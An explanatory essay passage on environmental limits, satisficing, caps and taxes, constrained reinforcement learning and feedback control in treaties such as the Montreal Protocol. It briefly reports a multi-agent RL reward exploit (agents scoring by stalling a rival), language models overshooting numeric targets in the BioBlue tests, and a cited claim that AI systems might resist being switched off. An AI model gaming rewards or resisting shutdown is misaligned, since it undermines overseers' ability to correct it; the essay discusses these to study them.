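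Scientists can set a limit at the edge of the Holocene range. In a November 2026 paper in *Science*, Su, Rockström and colleagues proposed a boundary for the world's ice, snow and frozen ground. For sea ice, they set it at the 5th percentile of the Holocene range, or 19.8 million square kilometres. The area in 2024 was 16.5 million. The comparison shows that sea-ice area has become unusually low, but not how dangerous that is. Using the 5th percentile instead of the 1st is a convention. The researchers call their boundaries precautionary and provisional.

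### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

In the Breakthrough Institute's journal, Jessica Weinkle calls the framework "inherently arbitrary" and argues that it presents a moral philosophy as technical science. She also traces its ideas to *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report that she links to coercive population policies. That history might make readers wary of how governments could use the boundaries, but it is irrelevant to whether 350 ppm of carbon dioxide is dangerous.

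Her point about values is stronger. Rockström and colleagues write that they set boundaries "purely on biophysical grounds", without considering human needs or what is feasible. Yet they apply the precautionary principle, and no measurement can establish how cautious to be. The P2P Foundation reproduces an article, based on the original 2009 papers, that acknowledges this judgment more openly. It describes thresholds as features of the Earth system, but calls the violation of a boundary "a subjective judgment by humanity" about how close to danger to go.

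Frank Biermann and Rakhyun Kim of Utrecht University raise a different objection, about who makes that judgement. According to *Critical review of the planetary-boundary approach*, the university's summary of their 2020 paper, they object that experts and professors, rather than the public, decide on humanity's operating space. They consider talk of global limits unjust unless it accounts for colonialism and overconsumption in rich countries.

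Partly in response to concerns about justice, the Earth Commission, an international group of scientists that Rockström co-chairs, has added "just" limits intended to prevent significant harm to people. Its safe limit for the climate is 1.5°C of warming, and its just limit is 1°C. The safe and just limits are the same for phosphorus, freshwater and the biosphere. Rockström, Denton and colleagues (2026) note in *Charting a Transformational Course Toward a Safe and Just Future* that humanity has already crossed several of these limits. The Commission's limits make the ethical judgement explicit, but they do not answer Biermann and Kim's complaint, because experts still choose the numbers.

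Setting a limit involves both a physical question about risk and an ethical one about how much risk to accept. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a large ice sheet eventually collapsing is 5% at 350 ppm of carbon dioxide, 20% at 400 ppm and 50% at 450 ppm. New evidence about ice could show that these percentages are wrong, but it could not settle whether to accept a 5% or a 20% chance. A family on a low-lying island and the owner of an oilfield could agree on every percentage and still want different limits.

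Choosing the Holocene as a reference also involves a value judgement, since the Earth has been both much colder and much warmer. Rockström and colleagues say they want to keep the planet in a manageable "Holocene-like" state rather than restore it to how it was before people changed it. Few people would object to conditions in which crops grow reliably, so this choice is the least controversial of the framework's value judgements.

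The level of caution matters more for some boundaries than for others. If the scientists had been less cautious and placed every boundary halfway between its 2023 position and its high-risk line, humanity would still have crossed the boundaries for the climate, nutrients and the biosphere. Carbon dioxide, for example, is at 426 ppm, and the halfway limit would be 400. Nitrogen is at 165 million tonnes, and its limit would be 72. Forests would be very close to their limit, with 64% of the original area remaining against a minimum of 64.5%. Freshwater and ocean acidification would be back within their limits. The test does not apply to novel entities because they have no high-risk line.

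## Limits as constraints and enough as a target

Once people agree on a limit, someone has to build it into decisions. A government can charge for damage, forbid damage beyond a certain point, or stop maximising output and ask only that everything important is good enough. These approaches can lead to the same result when conditions are stable and everyone knows the costs, but they go wrong in different ways.

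### Penalties, constraints and satisficing

Let P(s) be the value of a proxy such as output in state s, and D(s) the damage, such as emissions. With a penalty, an optimiser maximises

P(s) − λD(s),

where λ (lambda) is the charge for each unit of damage. Enough extra output can justify any amount of damage. With a constraint, the optimiser has to

maximise P(s) subject to D(s) ≤ L,

and no gain in output makes it acceptable to exceed the limit L. Satisficing, a term that the American social scientist Herbert Simon introduced in the 1950s, means accepting any state in which

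P(s) ≥ a and D(s) ≤ L,

where a is enough output. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, recommend satisficing as an alternative to maximising growth. They define it as meeting several thresholds at once, none of which can substitute for another, without taking any single objective to an extreme. Their main example is the Doughnut.

One weakness of penalties is that people may treat them as prices. In a study published in 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini arranged for day-care centres in Haifa to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, perhaps because they felt they were paying for the extra time.

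### The two-feature example with a floor

In Neth's example, an optimiser that maximised x drove y to zero and reduced the true objective, x + y, to 4.25. If a rule stops y from falling below a floor and the budget remains 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, the optimiser leaves y exactly at the floor, because any higher y would use resources that could raise x. A floor of 3 uses 8 of the 20 units, and the other 12 allow an x of about 3.58.

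| Floor under y | x | True objective | Shadow price of the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 | 0.67 |
| 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 4.00 |

A floor of 3 comes within 0.06 of the best possible result, even though the optimiser still maximises only x. A floor of 1 is too low to help a society that started at (3, 3), with a value of 6. Any floor between 2 and 4 leaves that society at least as well off as before, so an inexact floor can still be useful.

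The shadow price of a constraint is how much the optimiser would gain, per unit, from loosening it slightly. Here it equals 2^y/2^x. At a floor of 3, lowering the floor by 0.01 would raise x by about 0.0067. People who value x and y equally should raise the floor as long as its shadow price is below 1. Using the shadow price this way requires knowing how much y is worth compared with x, which is often what people were unsure about.

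A penalty can produce the same state without a floor. If the optimiser loses 0.67 points for each unit by which y falls, it chooses (3.58, 3). But if the market price of x doubles, the optimiser gains twice as much from each unit of x. The unchanged penalty then has half the relative weight, and y falls to 2.32. A floor of 3 would have prevented this. Similarly, a fixed charge on damage can lose its effect as an economy grows richer.

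A floor protects only the feature it applies to. Suppose people also value a third feature, z, and the budget is 2^x + 2^y + 2^z ≤ 30. A society starts at (3, 3, 3), worth 9, and sets a floor of 3 on y but none on z. The optimiser reduces z to zero and raises x to 4.39, for a total of 7.39. With a floor of 3 on z as well, the total would be 9.81. Neth makes a similar point, that several proxies used together can still miss a feature nobody can measure.

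### Caps and taxes

A cap is a constraint on total use, and a tax is a penalty on each unit. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which does better when a government is unsure how much it will cost firms to comply.

Suppose a ministry wants factories to cut pollution. It expects the best cut to be 50 tonnes, where the last tonne costs $50 to cut and prevents $50 of damage. Each tonne costs $1 more to cut than the one before. After the ministry sets its policy, the factories discover that every tonne costs either $20 more or $20 less than expected, with equal probability. Under a cap, they cut 50 tonnes in either case. Under a tax of $50 a tonne, they cut until the next tonne would cost more than the tax, which means 30 tonnes if costs are high and 70 if costs are low.

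Which policy is better depends on how quickly the benefit of a further cut declines.

| Fall in benefit with each further tonne | Ideal cut if costs are high or low | Average loss with the cap | Average loss with the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 45 or 55 tonnes | $50 | $450 |
| $0.25 | 34 or 66 tonnes | $160 | $10 |

In general, when these relationships are straight lines, the average advantage of the tax is

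σ²(c − b) / 2c²,

where σ² is the variance of the error in the expected cost, c is how fast the cost per tonne rises, and b is how fast the benefit per tonne falls. The tax does better if c is larger than b, and the cap does better if b is larger. Near an ecological threshold b is large, which favours a cap.

Weitzman's result supports different policies for carbon dioxide over short and long periods. One year's emissions add little to what is already in the atmosphere, so a tonne does about as much harm whether that year's total is high or low. This favours a tax on annual emissions. The case for a cap is stronger for emissions over several decades, if the total could push an ice sheet past a point of collapse. Governments can combine the two by capping emissions but selling extra permits at a fixed high price. This protects firms from extreme costs, but it allows emissions to exceed the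 cap.

O'Neill and colleagues favour caps and high taxes to counter the rebound effect, and write that caps guarantee sustainability. Caps stop the extra use that follows an efficiency gain, because higher demand raises the price of permits rather than total use. But a cap guarantees sustainability only if it is low enough, covers every important source and is enforced. A cap on timber from one country, for example, may simply move the felling to another.

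### Dividing a global limit

Someone also has to divide a global cap among countries. Suppose two countries share a limit of 100 tonnes, and the richer one has 20% of the people but produces 60% of current emissions. Equal shares per person would give it 20 tonnes, while shares based on current emissions would give it 60. If its equal per-person share were reduced to account for past emissions, it might get less than 20. Measurement alone cannot settle which division is fair, just as it cannot settle the choice of limit.

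Permit trading between companies can separate who pays for cuts from who makes them. Suppose two factories must each cut 10 tonnes, which costs one $20 a tonne and the other $80. Without trading, they would spend $1,000 in total. If the cheaper factory cuts all 20 tonnes and sells ten permits to the other for $50 each, the total cost falls to $400 and both factories are better off. In a competitive market with low trading costs, the companies that can cut most cheaply make the cuts however the government hands out the permits, although the handout still determines who becomes richer.

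Permit trading suits carbon dioxide, but both trading and a single global limit suit freshwater poorly. If a farm in a dry valley buys permits from a farm in a wet one, the dry valley's river may disappear even though total water use stays within the cap.

### Constraints in reinforcement learning

Many decisions affect which choices are available later, as in a fishery. Researchers in reinforcement learning describe such problems as Markov decision processes. These consist of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward r at each step. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c at each step and a limit d on the total. The program looks for the policy that will

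maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d.

E stands for the average over everything that might happen, and γ (gamma) is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight.

A common way to enforce a limit d on a policy's average cost is to subtract λ times the cost from the reward and adjust λ during training. The program raises λ when the average cost is above d and lowers it, though never below zero, when the average cost is below d. When this works, λ settles near the shadow price of the limit, so the developer has to choose the limit but not the size of the penalty.

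The resulting constraint is weaker than it looks because it limits only the average cost across runs. Suppose the cost is 1 if a lake's fish die out and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, a limit of 0.05 allows the fish to die out in one run out of twenty. That failure rate may be acceptable for a delivery robot that drops parcels, but not for an ocean that can't be replaced. Discounting weakens the constraint further. If γ is 0.96, damage after 100 steps counts for less than 2% of the same damage now, so a policy can meet the limit by postponing the damage. The program may also break the limit many times while learning, which is harmless only in a simulation.

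### The viability kernel

Viability theory, developed by the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin, requires a system to stay within its limits at every future moment. The viability kernel is the set of states from which at least one policy can achieve this:

kernel = {states within the limits from which some policy keeps every later state within the limits}.

The lake in the earlier fishing example has room for 1,000 tonnes of fish and a growth rate of 40%. Suppose the stock must never fall below 200 tonnes, and the town needs to catch at least 80 tonnes a year. A lake with 250 tonnes meets both conditions today. But a stock of 250 tonnes adds only 75 tonnes a year, so catching 80 shrinks it, and the smaller stock grows even less. The stock falls below 200 tonnes within six years.

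The stock adds 80 tonnes a year when it reaches about 276 tonnes, so the kernel starts there. If the town needed 100 tonnes of fish a year, the kernel would start at 500. If it needed 110, there would be no kernel, because the lake can never replace that much in a year. An official who checks only whether the lake is currently within its limits would treat stocks of 250 and 300 tonnes the same, although only the larger stock can stay within them.

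### Reinforcement learning in World-Earth models

World-Earth models are simplified simulations that link the economy to the climate. In Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues (2019), in *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies*, a program learned to manage two of them. One, called AYS, has just three variables:

- A, the carbon in the atmosphere above the pre-industrial level
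- Y, the world's economic output per year
- S, accumulated knowledge of renewable energy, which makes it cheaper.

Output grows at 3% a year minus climate damage. The damage increases with the carbon stock, A, and cancels growth at about 350 billion tonnes of carbon. The limits are a maximum of 345 billion tonnes and a minimum output of $40 trillion a year. The starting point, meant to resemble the present, is 240 billion tonnes and $70 trillion. If nobody acts, the system drifts to a stagnant fossil-fuel economy that exceeds the carbon limit. At each step the program can halve the basic growth rate, make renewables cheaper relative to fossil fuels, do both or do neither.

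Strnad and colleagues compared a reward that gave a point for each step within the limits with one that grew with the distance from them. The distance reward always led the trained program to a state with no excess carbon and endlessly growing output. With the points reward, some runs ended there, but others ended close to the minimum output with no renewable knowledge left. In that state, the program could stay within the limits only by intervening repeatedly, and it could no longer reach the better future.

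The successful policies began by slowing growth and supporting renewables together, because neither measure was enough on its own at first. They also had to stop slowing growth in time. At the starting level of carbon, climate damage takes about 2.1 percentage points off growth, so a basic rate of 1.5% means that output shrinks by about 0.6% a year. The program found routes that an earlier viability study had judged impossible. That study divided the possible states into a grid, which can make the computed viability kernel (the set of states from which the system can stay within its limits) smaller than the real one.

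The other model has seven variables, including population and the carbon stored on land. Partly trained programs often did nothing between years 20 and 60, which kept the system within its limits for decades but led to a breach after year 100. With more training, the program learned to act earlier, but its success later declined, probably because its memory had filled with experiences from the easy later years. It also did much worse when the researchers added noise to its observations.

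*Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?* (Wolf, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) tested four learning methods in AYS and also found that early action was important. One version of the reward halved a program's score when it used one policy and quartered it when it used both. Successful programs still used policies at the beginning, despite the lower score. From some starting points, every program failed, though Wolf and colleagues could not establish whether success was impossible or the programs had missed it. Their stated carbon limit of 600 billion tonnes is much looser than the usual 345 billion.

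*Crafting desirable climate trajectories with RL explored socio-environmental simulations* (Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) later replaced the single world manager with several agents, each with its own economy but all sharing one atmosphere. When every agent received the distance reward, groups of eight reached the good outcome in 90% of runs from identical starts and 94% from different ones. Success was much rarer when one agent maximised its own output, and rarer still when one maximised carbon. An agent that suffered less from climate damage collected more reward but made the good outcome less likely for everyone, as in an open-access fishery.

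The reward was also easy to exploit. Without a discount on later rewards, an agent could score more by slowing down a carbon-maximising rival indefinitely than by reaching the good outcome, because every extra step within the limits earned points. Rudd-Jones and colleagues restored the discount to prevent this, although discounting also allows an agent to postpone damage.

These models are weak evidence about whether real economies can grow within ecological limits. In AYS, output harms nature only through carbon, and renewable energy can replace fossil fuels completely. These assumptions make endless growth without damage possible, since the model includes no land, water or materials that could run short. The finding that growth must slow for a while also depends on the numbers chosen for the model. The results more likely to apply to real economies are that delay can put good outcomes out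 of reach and that states within the limits can lead to very different outcomes. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Simulation for Environmental Policy Synthesis* (2025) proposes more detailed simulations, with agents representing different regions.

### Language models that should hold a target

A program trained on a reward is built to maximise it, but one might expect a language model to stop when told how much is enough. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this with two small 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model played four simple text games ten times each, for 100 steps a game.

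In one game, each model had to keep a single quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up and down. Each unit the model added earned a point, but if the quantity moved more than 10 away from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of the gap. Both models mostly succeeded, and they added nothing when the quantity was too high.

With two such quantities, each with its own target, both models often went wrong. In one run, GPT-4o mini held both quantities close to their targets for about 40 steps, then kept adding to one until it was more than 200 above its target. In another, it added larger and larger amounts, up to 325 in a single step. That step gained 325 points but lost about 110,000, because the quantity was by then almost 11,000 above its target. The model received both figures at every step.

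Another game had no upper target but gave diminishing returns on two goods and penalised imbalance between them. The models could add at most 10 units per step across the two goods. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with a fairly even split, then put all 10 units into one good from step 11 until the end. Telling the models to balance the goods reduced these failures but did not eliminate them. In the last game, where the models harvested a renewable resource, Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much and GPT-4o mini too little.

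The limit of 10 units a step was a hard constraint because the software rejected any larger request and prompted the model again. The models rarely, if ever, made such a request. The targets were enforced only by penalties, which the models could ignore. A developer who needs to keep a quantity within a range therefore has good reason to put the limit in the surrounding software as well as in the instructions.

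Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have copied their own recent actions, or fallen back on a habit of maximising, but they did not test these explanations. They report no overall failure rates, only that the patterns recurred. The experiment shows that a model can understand a target and still drift from it, but not how often today's much stronger models would do so.

*SimulCost* (2026) provides some more recent evidence of models failing to stop at enough. It had language models choose settings for physics simulations, where every attempt added to the total computation. Experts who read the models' reasoning found cases where a model had an acceptable answer early but kept looking for the optimum, despite explicit instructions that all attempts counted. They also found the opposite mistake, where a model stopped at the first result that met the basic test and missed signs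 that something was wrong with it.

### Choosing among acceptable outcomes

Thresholds often leave many acceptable options. In the two-feature example, requiring both x and y to be at least 3 allows (3, 3), worth 6, as well as the best state, worth 6.64. A satisficer might choose either, but its choice would be at most 0.64 below the best. If the thresholds were 1, it might settle for (1, 1), which is worth 2. The points reward in the World-Earth models was a similar rule, and both a secure future and a precarious one satisfied it.

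Defenders of satisficing can reply that voters should make the remaining choice, and that a rule that leaves them room to do so is better than a formula that doesn't. This is a good reply when every acceptable option is tolerable, as in the example with thresholds of 3. But a computer program or a ministry still needs some way to choose. If it picks the acceptable option with the most output, it is again maximising under a constraint, with the same risk to anything the thresholds omit. Choosing the option that uses the fewest resources, here (3, 3), is safer for nature but may give up improvements people would have wanted.

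Thresholds can also be impossible to meet together. If x and y must both be at least 4, they need 32 units of resources, but only 20 are available. Satisficing alone does not indicate which should fall short. This is a practical problem for the Doughnut. Daniel O'Neill and three co-authors reported in 2018 that no country met its people's basic needs at a level of resource use that the whole world could sustain. Until one does, governments need priorities as well as thresholds to decide which shortfalls to reduce first.

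### Gaming a threshold

A pass mark gives people a reason to concentrate on cases just below it. In 2005 the sociologist Jennifer Booher-Jennings described a Texas primary school judged by how many pupils passed a state test. Teachers gave more help to children close to passing and less to those with little chance. A target based on average scores would have rewarded progress by every child, although teachers could still have drilled pupils for the test.

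An environmental limit creates a similar incentive to stop exactly at the line. The optimiser with a floor of 3 leaves y at 3, where any bad year or measurement error means a breach. If y varies by up to half a unit from year to year, a regulator who needs it to stay above 3 has to set the floor at 3.5. In the two-feature example, that safety margin lowers the total only slightly, to about 6.62.

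A margin does not help if someone falsifies the measurement. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected laboratory tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. The cars met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times that limit on the road.

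## Correcting course: feedback control and closed material loops

Regulators missed Volkswagen's cheating for years because they seldom tested its cars on the road. Feedback control depends on measuring the result that matters and adjusting the action when that result is off target. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting, turns the heating on or off, and repeats. Engineers call this closed-loop control. A timer that runs the boiler from six to nine every morning uses open-loop control, because it follows the same schedule whatever the temperature.

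A thermostat works without any information about the walls or the weather, whereas someone setting a heating timer has to predict their effect on the room. But the thermostat needs an accurate, recent temperature reading.

### A fixed quota and a fixed percentage

In the earlier fishing example (a lake with 1,000 tonnes of fish when full and a growth rate of 40%), a bad winter cut the stock to 450 tonnes. It kept shrinking under a fixed quota of 100 tonnes a year, because a stock of that size adds only 99. The gap between catch and growth widens every year. The stock falls to 400 tonnes after 25 years and 300 after about 37, and no fish are left after 45.

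Now suppose the fleet takes 20% of whatever is in the lake. It catches 90 tonnes in the first year, 9 less than the stock adds. The stock stops growing when the catch equals the growth:

0.4(1 − N/1,000) = 0.2, which gives N = 500.

After ten years the lake holds about 493 tonnes, and the annual catch is close to 100 tonnes, the same yearly catch that emptied the lake under the quota. The rule also works after much worse shocks, and would let a stock of 100 tonnes recover to 450 in about 18 years.

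This makes the fishers' income unsteady. When only 100 tonnes of fish are left, they are allowed to catch 20, but a crew with a loan on its boat still has to repay it. Some real management plans limit how far a quota can change from one year to the next, which makes incomes steadier but slows the correction.

### Wrong and late measurements

The percentage rule needs an estimate of the stock. If surveyors always overestimate it by 50%, a fleet aiming to take 20% takes 30%, and the stock settles at 250 tonnes instead of 500, with a catch of 75. If they overestimate it by 100%, the fleet takes 40%, which is as fast as the fish can multiply, and the stock declines towards zero. A 15% target is safer. It yields about 94 tonnes a year with accurate surveys, and still leaves about 438 tonnes in the lake with the 50% error.

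An estimate that stays the same while the stock falls is worse than one that is consistently too high. The trawlers' catch per hour stayed high while northern cod declined. If a similar measure kept the lake's estimate at 600 tonnes, the 20% rule would allow a catch of 120 tonnes every year, in effect a fixed quota larger than the lake can ever replace in a year.

Late estimates cause a different problem. The table shows the fish stock in a lake that starts fully stocked, where the fleet's catch equals 20% of the stock some years earlier.

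| Age of the stock estimate | Lowest stock (tonnes) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Up to date | 500 | Declines smoothly to 500 |
| 3 years | 333 | Falls too far, then recovers to about 500 |
| 4 years | 140 | Falls much too far, then recovers to about 500 |
| 5 years | 0 | Empty in the ninth year |

With a five-year delay, the fleet is still catching 200 tonnes a year when the stock has dropped to about 350 tonnes. By the time the quota falls, too few fish remain to support even the smaller catch.

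A gentler response can compensate for a delay. If the catch is 10% of the same five-year-old estimates, the fish stock never falls below 700 tonnes. It settles at 750 tonnes and yields 75 tonnes a year, a quarter less than the maximum. According to control theory, small swings around the target grow if the delay in years multiplied by the fraction caught each year exceeds π/2 (about 1.57). At 20%, the longest tolerable delay is a little under eight years. The full lake crashed with a shorter delay because its stock started far from the target.

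### World3 and overshoot

Delays on a global scale are central to *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens. The Club of Rome, a group of businesspeople, officials and scientists, commissioned their work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their computer model, World3, links population, industry, farming, non-renewable resources and long-lasting pollution. Some of its feedback loops amplify growth, since more people have more children and more factories can build more factories. Hunger, pollution and scarce resources hold growth back, but only after a delay.

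In World3, persistent pollution takes about 20 years to cause harm. If emissions grow by 3% a year, they are 81% higher by the time a given year's pollution causes harm. Even if people froze emissions then, the harm would keep increasing for another two decades. The same mechanism emptied the lake with the five-year delay.

In the book's standard run, industry uses up the most easily extracted resources, then has to devote a growing share of its capital to getting the rest. Eventually investment no longer replaces the machines that wear out. Industrial output falls in the first decades of the twenty-first century, and food and population follow. When the team doubled the initial resources, growth lasted longer and pollution ended it instead. Policies that stabilised the model when they began in 1975 failed to do so if delayed until 2000.

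Several researchers have since compared World3's projections with observed data. In 2008 the Australian physicist Graham Turner found that 30 years of data followed the standard run fairly closely. Gaya Herrington's 2021 comparison, which used a later version of the model, found the best fit with two other scenarios, one that assumes doubled resources and ends in collapse, and another that assumes very rapid technological progress and ends in a milder decline. In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues published a study that refitted the model's parameters to recent data. The refitted model still produced overshoot and collapse, with somewhat later peaks.

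These comparisons are weaker support than they look, because most of the scenarios grow similarly until about 2020. Data up to then can confirm the growth but can hardly test the collapse that follows. Herrington herself noted that the scenarios had not yet diverged much.

Economists attacked the assumptions. In *Models of Doom* (1973), a group at the University of Sussex showed that modest but continuing improvements in resource supply and pollution control could postpone the collapse indefinitely. William Nordhaus, reviewing World3's closely related predecessor, complained that nobody had checked the model's relationships against data and that it contained no prices. When copper runs short, its price rises, and people look for more of it, use less or switch to aluminium.

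Prices are a feedback signal, and often a fast one, so Nordhaus's objection weakens the standard run, where resources fail first. It applies less to the runs that end in pollution, because polluters don't have to pay a rising price as the atmosphere fills unless a government charges one. World3 is better evidence that growth combined with long delays can overshoot a limit than it is of when, or whether, the world economy will do so.

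### Updating the proxy

The thermostat and the fishing rule have fixed targets, but people can also correct the target. In an extension of their model, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let a person inspect the world at regular intervals. At each inspection the person can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the optimiser off.

Inspection alone provides no guarantee, because between two visits the optimiser might destroy a vast amount of some omitted feature for a tiny gain in the proxy. The only choice that is safe in the worst case is to switch the optimiser off immediately, which achieves nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the optimiser is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted feature only to free resources for the proxy.

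Under this assumption, the person should build the proxy from the features with the highest sensitivity, meaning the gain in the true objective per unit of resources used. Each small step then trades features that currently matter less for features that matter more. The person updates the proxy when the ranking of features changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this improves the true objective at every step until the most sensitive omitted feature matters as much as those in the proxy. The optimiser must move only a little between inspections, and it must not hinder the person's changes to its objective.

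In the two-feature example, where the true objective is x + y and the budget is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, suppose an optimiser has raised x to 4 while y is still 2, for a total of 6. An extra unit of resources now adds about four times as much to y as to x, so the person makes y the proxy. The optimiser then lowers x to raise y, and the total reaches its maximum of 6.64 when both are 3.32. If the person inspects late, after the optimiser has continued to y = 4 and x = 2, the total is back at 6.

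If the optimiser can also hold every omitted feature constant, the person reaches the best feasible state by repeatedly making a proxy from the most and least sensitive features.

Neth objects that the method needs the very measurements whose absence made people use a proxy. Any feature may eventually need to enter the proxy, so the person must be able to measure them all. Working out their sensitivities requires knowing how the true objective responds to each. Holding the omitted features constant is also hard if nobody can observe them. The objection is decisive against the guarantee, but less so against the practice of revising a proxy. A school inspector who notices that pupils have stopped reading for pleasure can add reading to the targets without being able to rank everything that matters in education.

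### Stopping when things get worse

Neth proposes a weaker rule called "chill optimization". People choose the best proxy they can, pursue it until the true objective starts to fall, then stop and look for a better one. They need to know only whether things are getting better or worse, not by how much. The rule closely resembles stopping a program's training early, and it does not guarantee reaching the best state or even improving on the present.

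Even the direction of change can be hard to detect, as it was for the ministry that tracked only its lake's catch. Neth adds that the effects of optimisation may be delayed, in which case the harm continues after people stop optimising. The harm can also be permanent, as when a fish stock goes extinct.

People also have to work out why things are getting worse. Neth points out that a natural disaster or a hostile rival could lower the true objective while optimising the proxy is still helping, in which case stopping would be a mistake. The rule would also end projects that make things worse before they make them better, such as closing a fishery so that it can recover.

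Finally, someone must be able to stop the optimisation when its target is failing. Governments may have legal or institutional reasons to continue, and an AI system might resist being switched off. Neth cites some evidence of such resistance in current language models, but notes that it is unclear how much of it is role-play. He still considers shutdown an easier problem than finding the ideal proxy for every state of the world.

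### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol is the clearest example of an environmental treaty that works as a feedback loop. It controls chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs harmful ultraviolet light high in the atmosphere. A scientific panel assesses the ozone layer every three or four years. The UN World Meteorological Organization's *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting* (2026) describes how the panel brings new problems to the treaty's member countries.

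The countries in the Montreal Protocol can tighten its controls. The original treaty would have halved CFC production by about the end of the century. As the evidence of damage grew, they agreed in 1990 to end production completely, and in 1992 to end it sooner. They can adjust the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers without waiting for each country to ratify the change, which shortens the delay between measuring and acting.

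The loop has also corrected a side effect of phasing out CFCs. Manufacturers replaced them with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, countries meeting in Kigali agreed an amendment to phase down HFCs. According to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026), the amendment should avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

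Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

The last two Antarctic seasons illustrate Neth's point about causes. The 2025 ozone hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. Scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and NASA attribute the 2026 hole's size to the weather. An unusually powerful ring of winds around Antarctica enlarged the area cold enough for ozone destruction, according to NOAA (2026). With the chemical levels of 2000, the hole could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger. Comparing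 only those two years might have suggested that the policy had begun to fail, and separating its effect from the weather's took decades of records and a good understanding of the chemistry.

### What the ozone loop missed

The Protocol does not restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstocks, the ingredients for making other chemicals. Negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would leak and that production would decline. In *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate that 3.6% typically leaks and report that feedstock use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024.

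Atmospheric measurements showed that emissions of carbon tetrachloride stayed at tens of thousands of tonnes a year after countries banned its other uses in 2010, far more than the assumed leakage could explain. If leakage continues at the current rate, the chlorine and bromine that destroy ozone at mid-latitudes will return to their 1980 level in 2073. The return would come in 2066 at the assumed 0.5% rate, and in 2065 with no feedstock emissions. Eliminating these emissions would therefore bring the return forward by eight years, about twice the gain of almost four years estimated in the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022).

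In an earlier case, the feedback loop exposed a violation. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. A year later Matt Rigby and colleagues used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell sharply. If there had been no stations near the source, scientists would have detected the violation but not known where it was happening.

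That makes the state of the monitoring network a serious weakness. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) relays a WMO warning that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing. The treaty's members discussed new stations in poorly covered regions at their November 2026 meeting in Kigali but could not agree on the arrangements, the Ozone Secretariat reports. They also considered the persistent gap between countries' reported emissions of HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, and the amount scientists observe. Their decision encourages countries to share measurements voluntarily and asks the scientific panel for more analysis.

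### The Paris Agreement's stocktake

The 2015 Paris Agreement also has a feedback loop. Every five years, governments take stock of their collective progress, and each is supposed to use the results to prepare its next national climate plan. The first stocktake ended in 2023 and showed that the world was far off course for limiting warming to 1.5°C.

The members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten a limit that binds them all. A stocktake can show that countries are collectively falling short, but each country still decides whether to change its own target.

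The loop has still had some effect. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text from the UN climate talks in Antalya, notes that some projections before the agreement put expected warming above 4°C, and that full implementation of current national plans would bring it to about 2.6°C. This improvement is a forecast that depends on countries keeping their promises, whereas the decline in ozone-depleting chemicals has been measured. Cheaper solar panels and batteries also account for part of the improvement in the warming forecast. According to the draft, 167 parties had submitted new plans by 18 November 2026. Countries at the talks failed to agree on a "pact", Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports.

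The design of the two treaties explains only part of the contrast. A few companies made most CFCs, substitutes soon became available, and not many people's livelihoods depended on the chemicals. Richer countries also pay poorer ones to comply, through a fund that will have $695 million for 2027–2029. Almost every industry uses fossil fuels, however, and a climate treaty whose members could vote to tighten one another's limits might have attracted far fewer members.

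### The other closed loop

In a circular economy, used materials return as inputs to production. People often call this a closed loop too, but it can exist without feedback control, as when a factory recycles all its scrap while nobody measures conditions at the mine. Feedback control can also exist without any reuse of materials, as when a fishery adjusts its quota every year.

A 2025 report by Circle Economy, a Dutch non-profit, estimated that recycled materials made up 6.9% of the 106 billion tonnes of material the world economy uses each year, down from 7.2% in the previous edition. The amount of recycled material had grown, but total use had grown faster.

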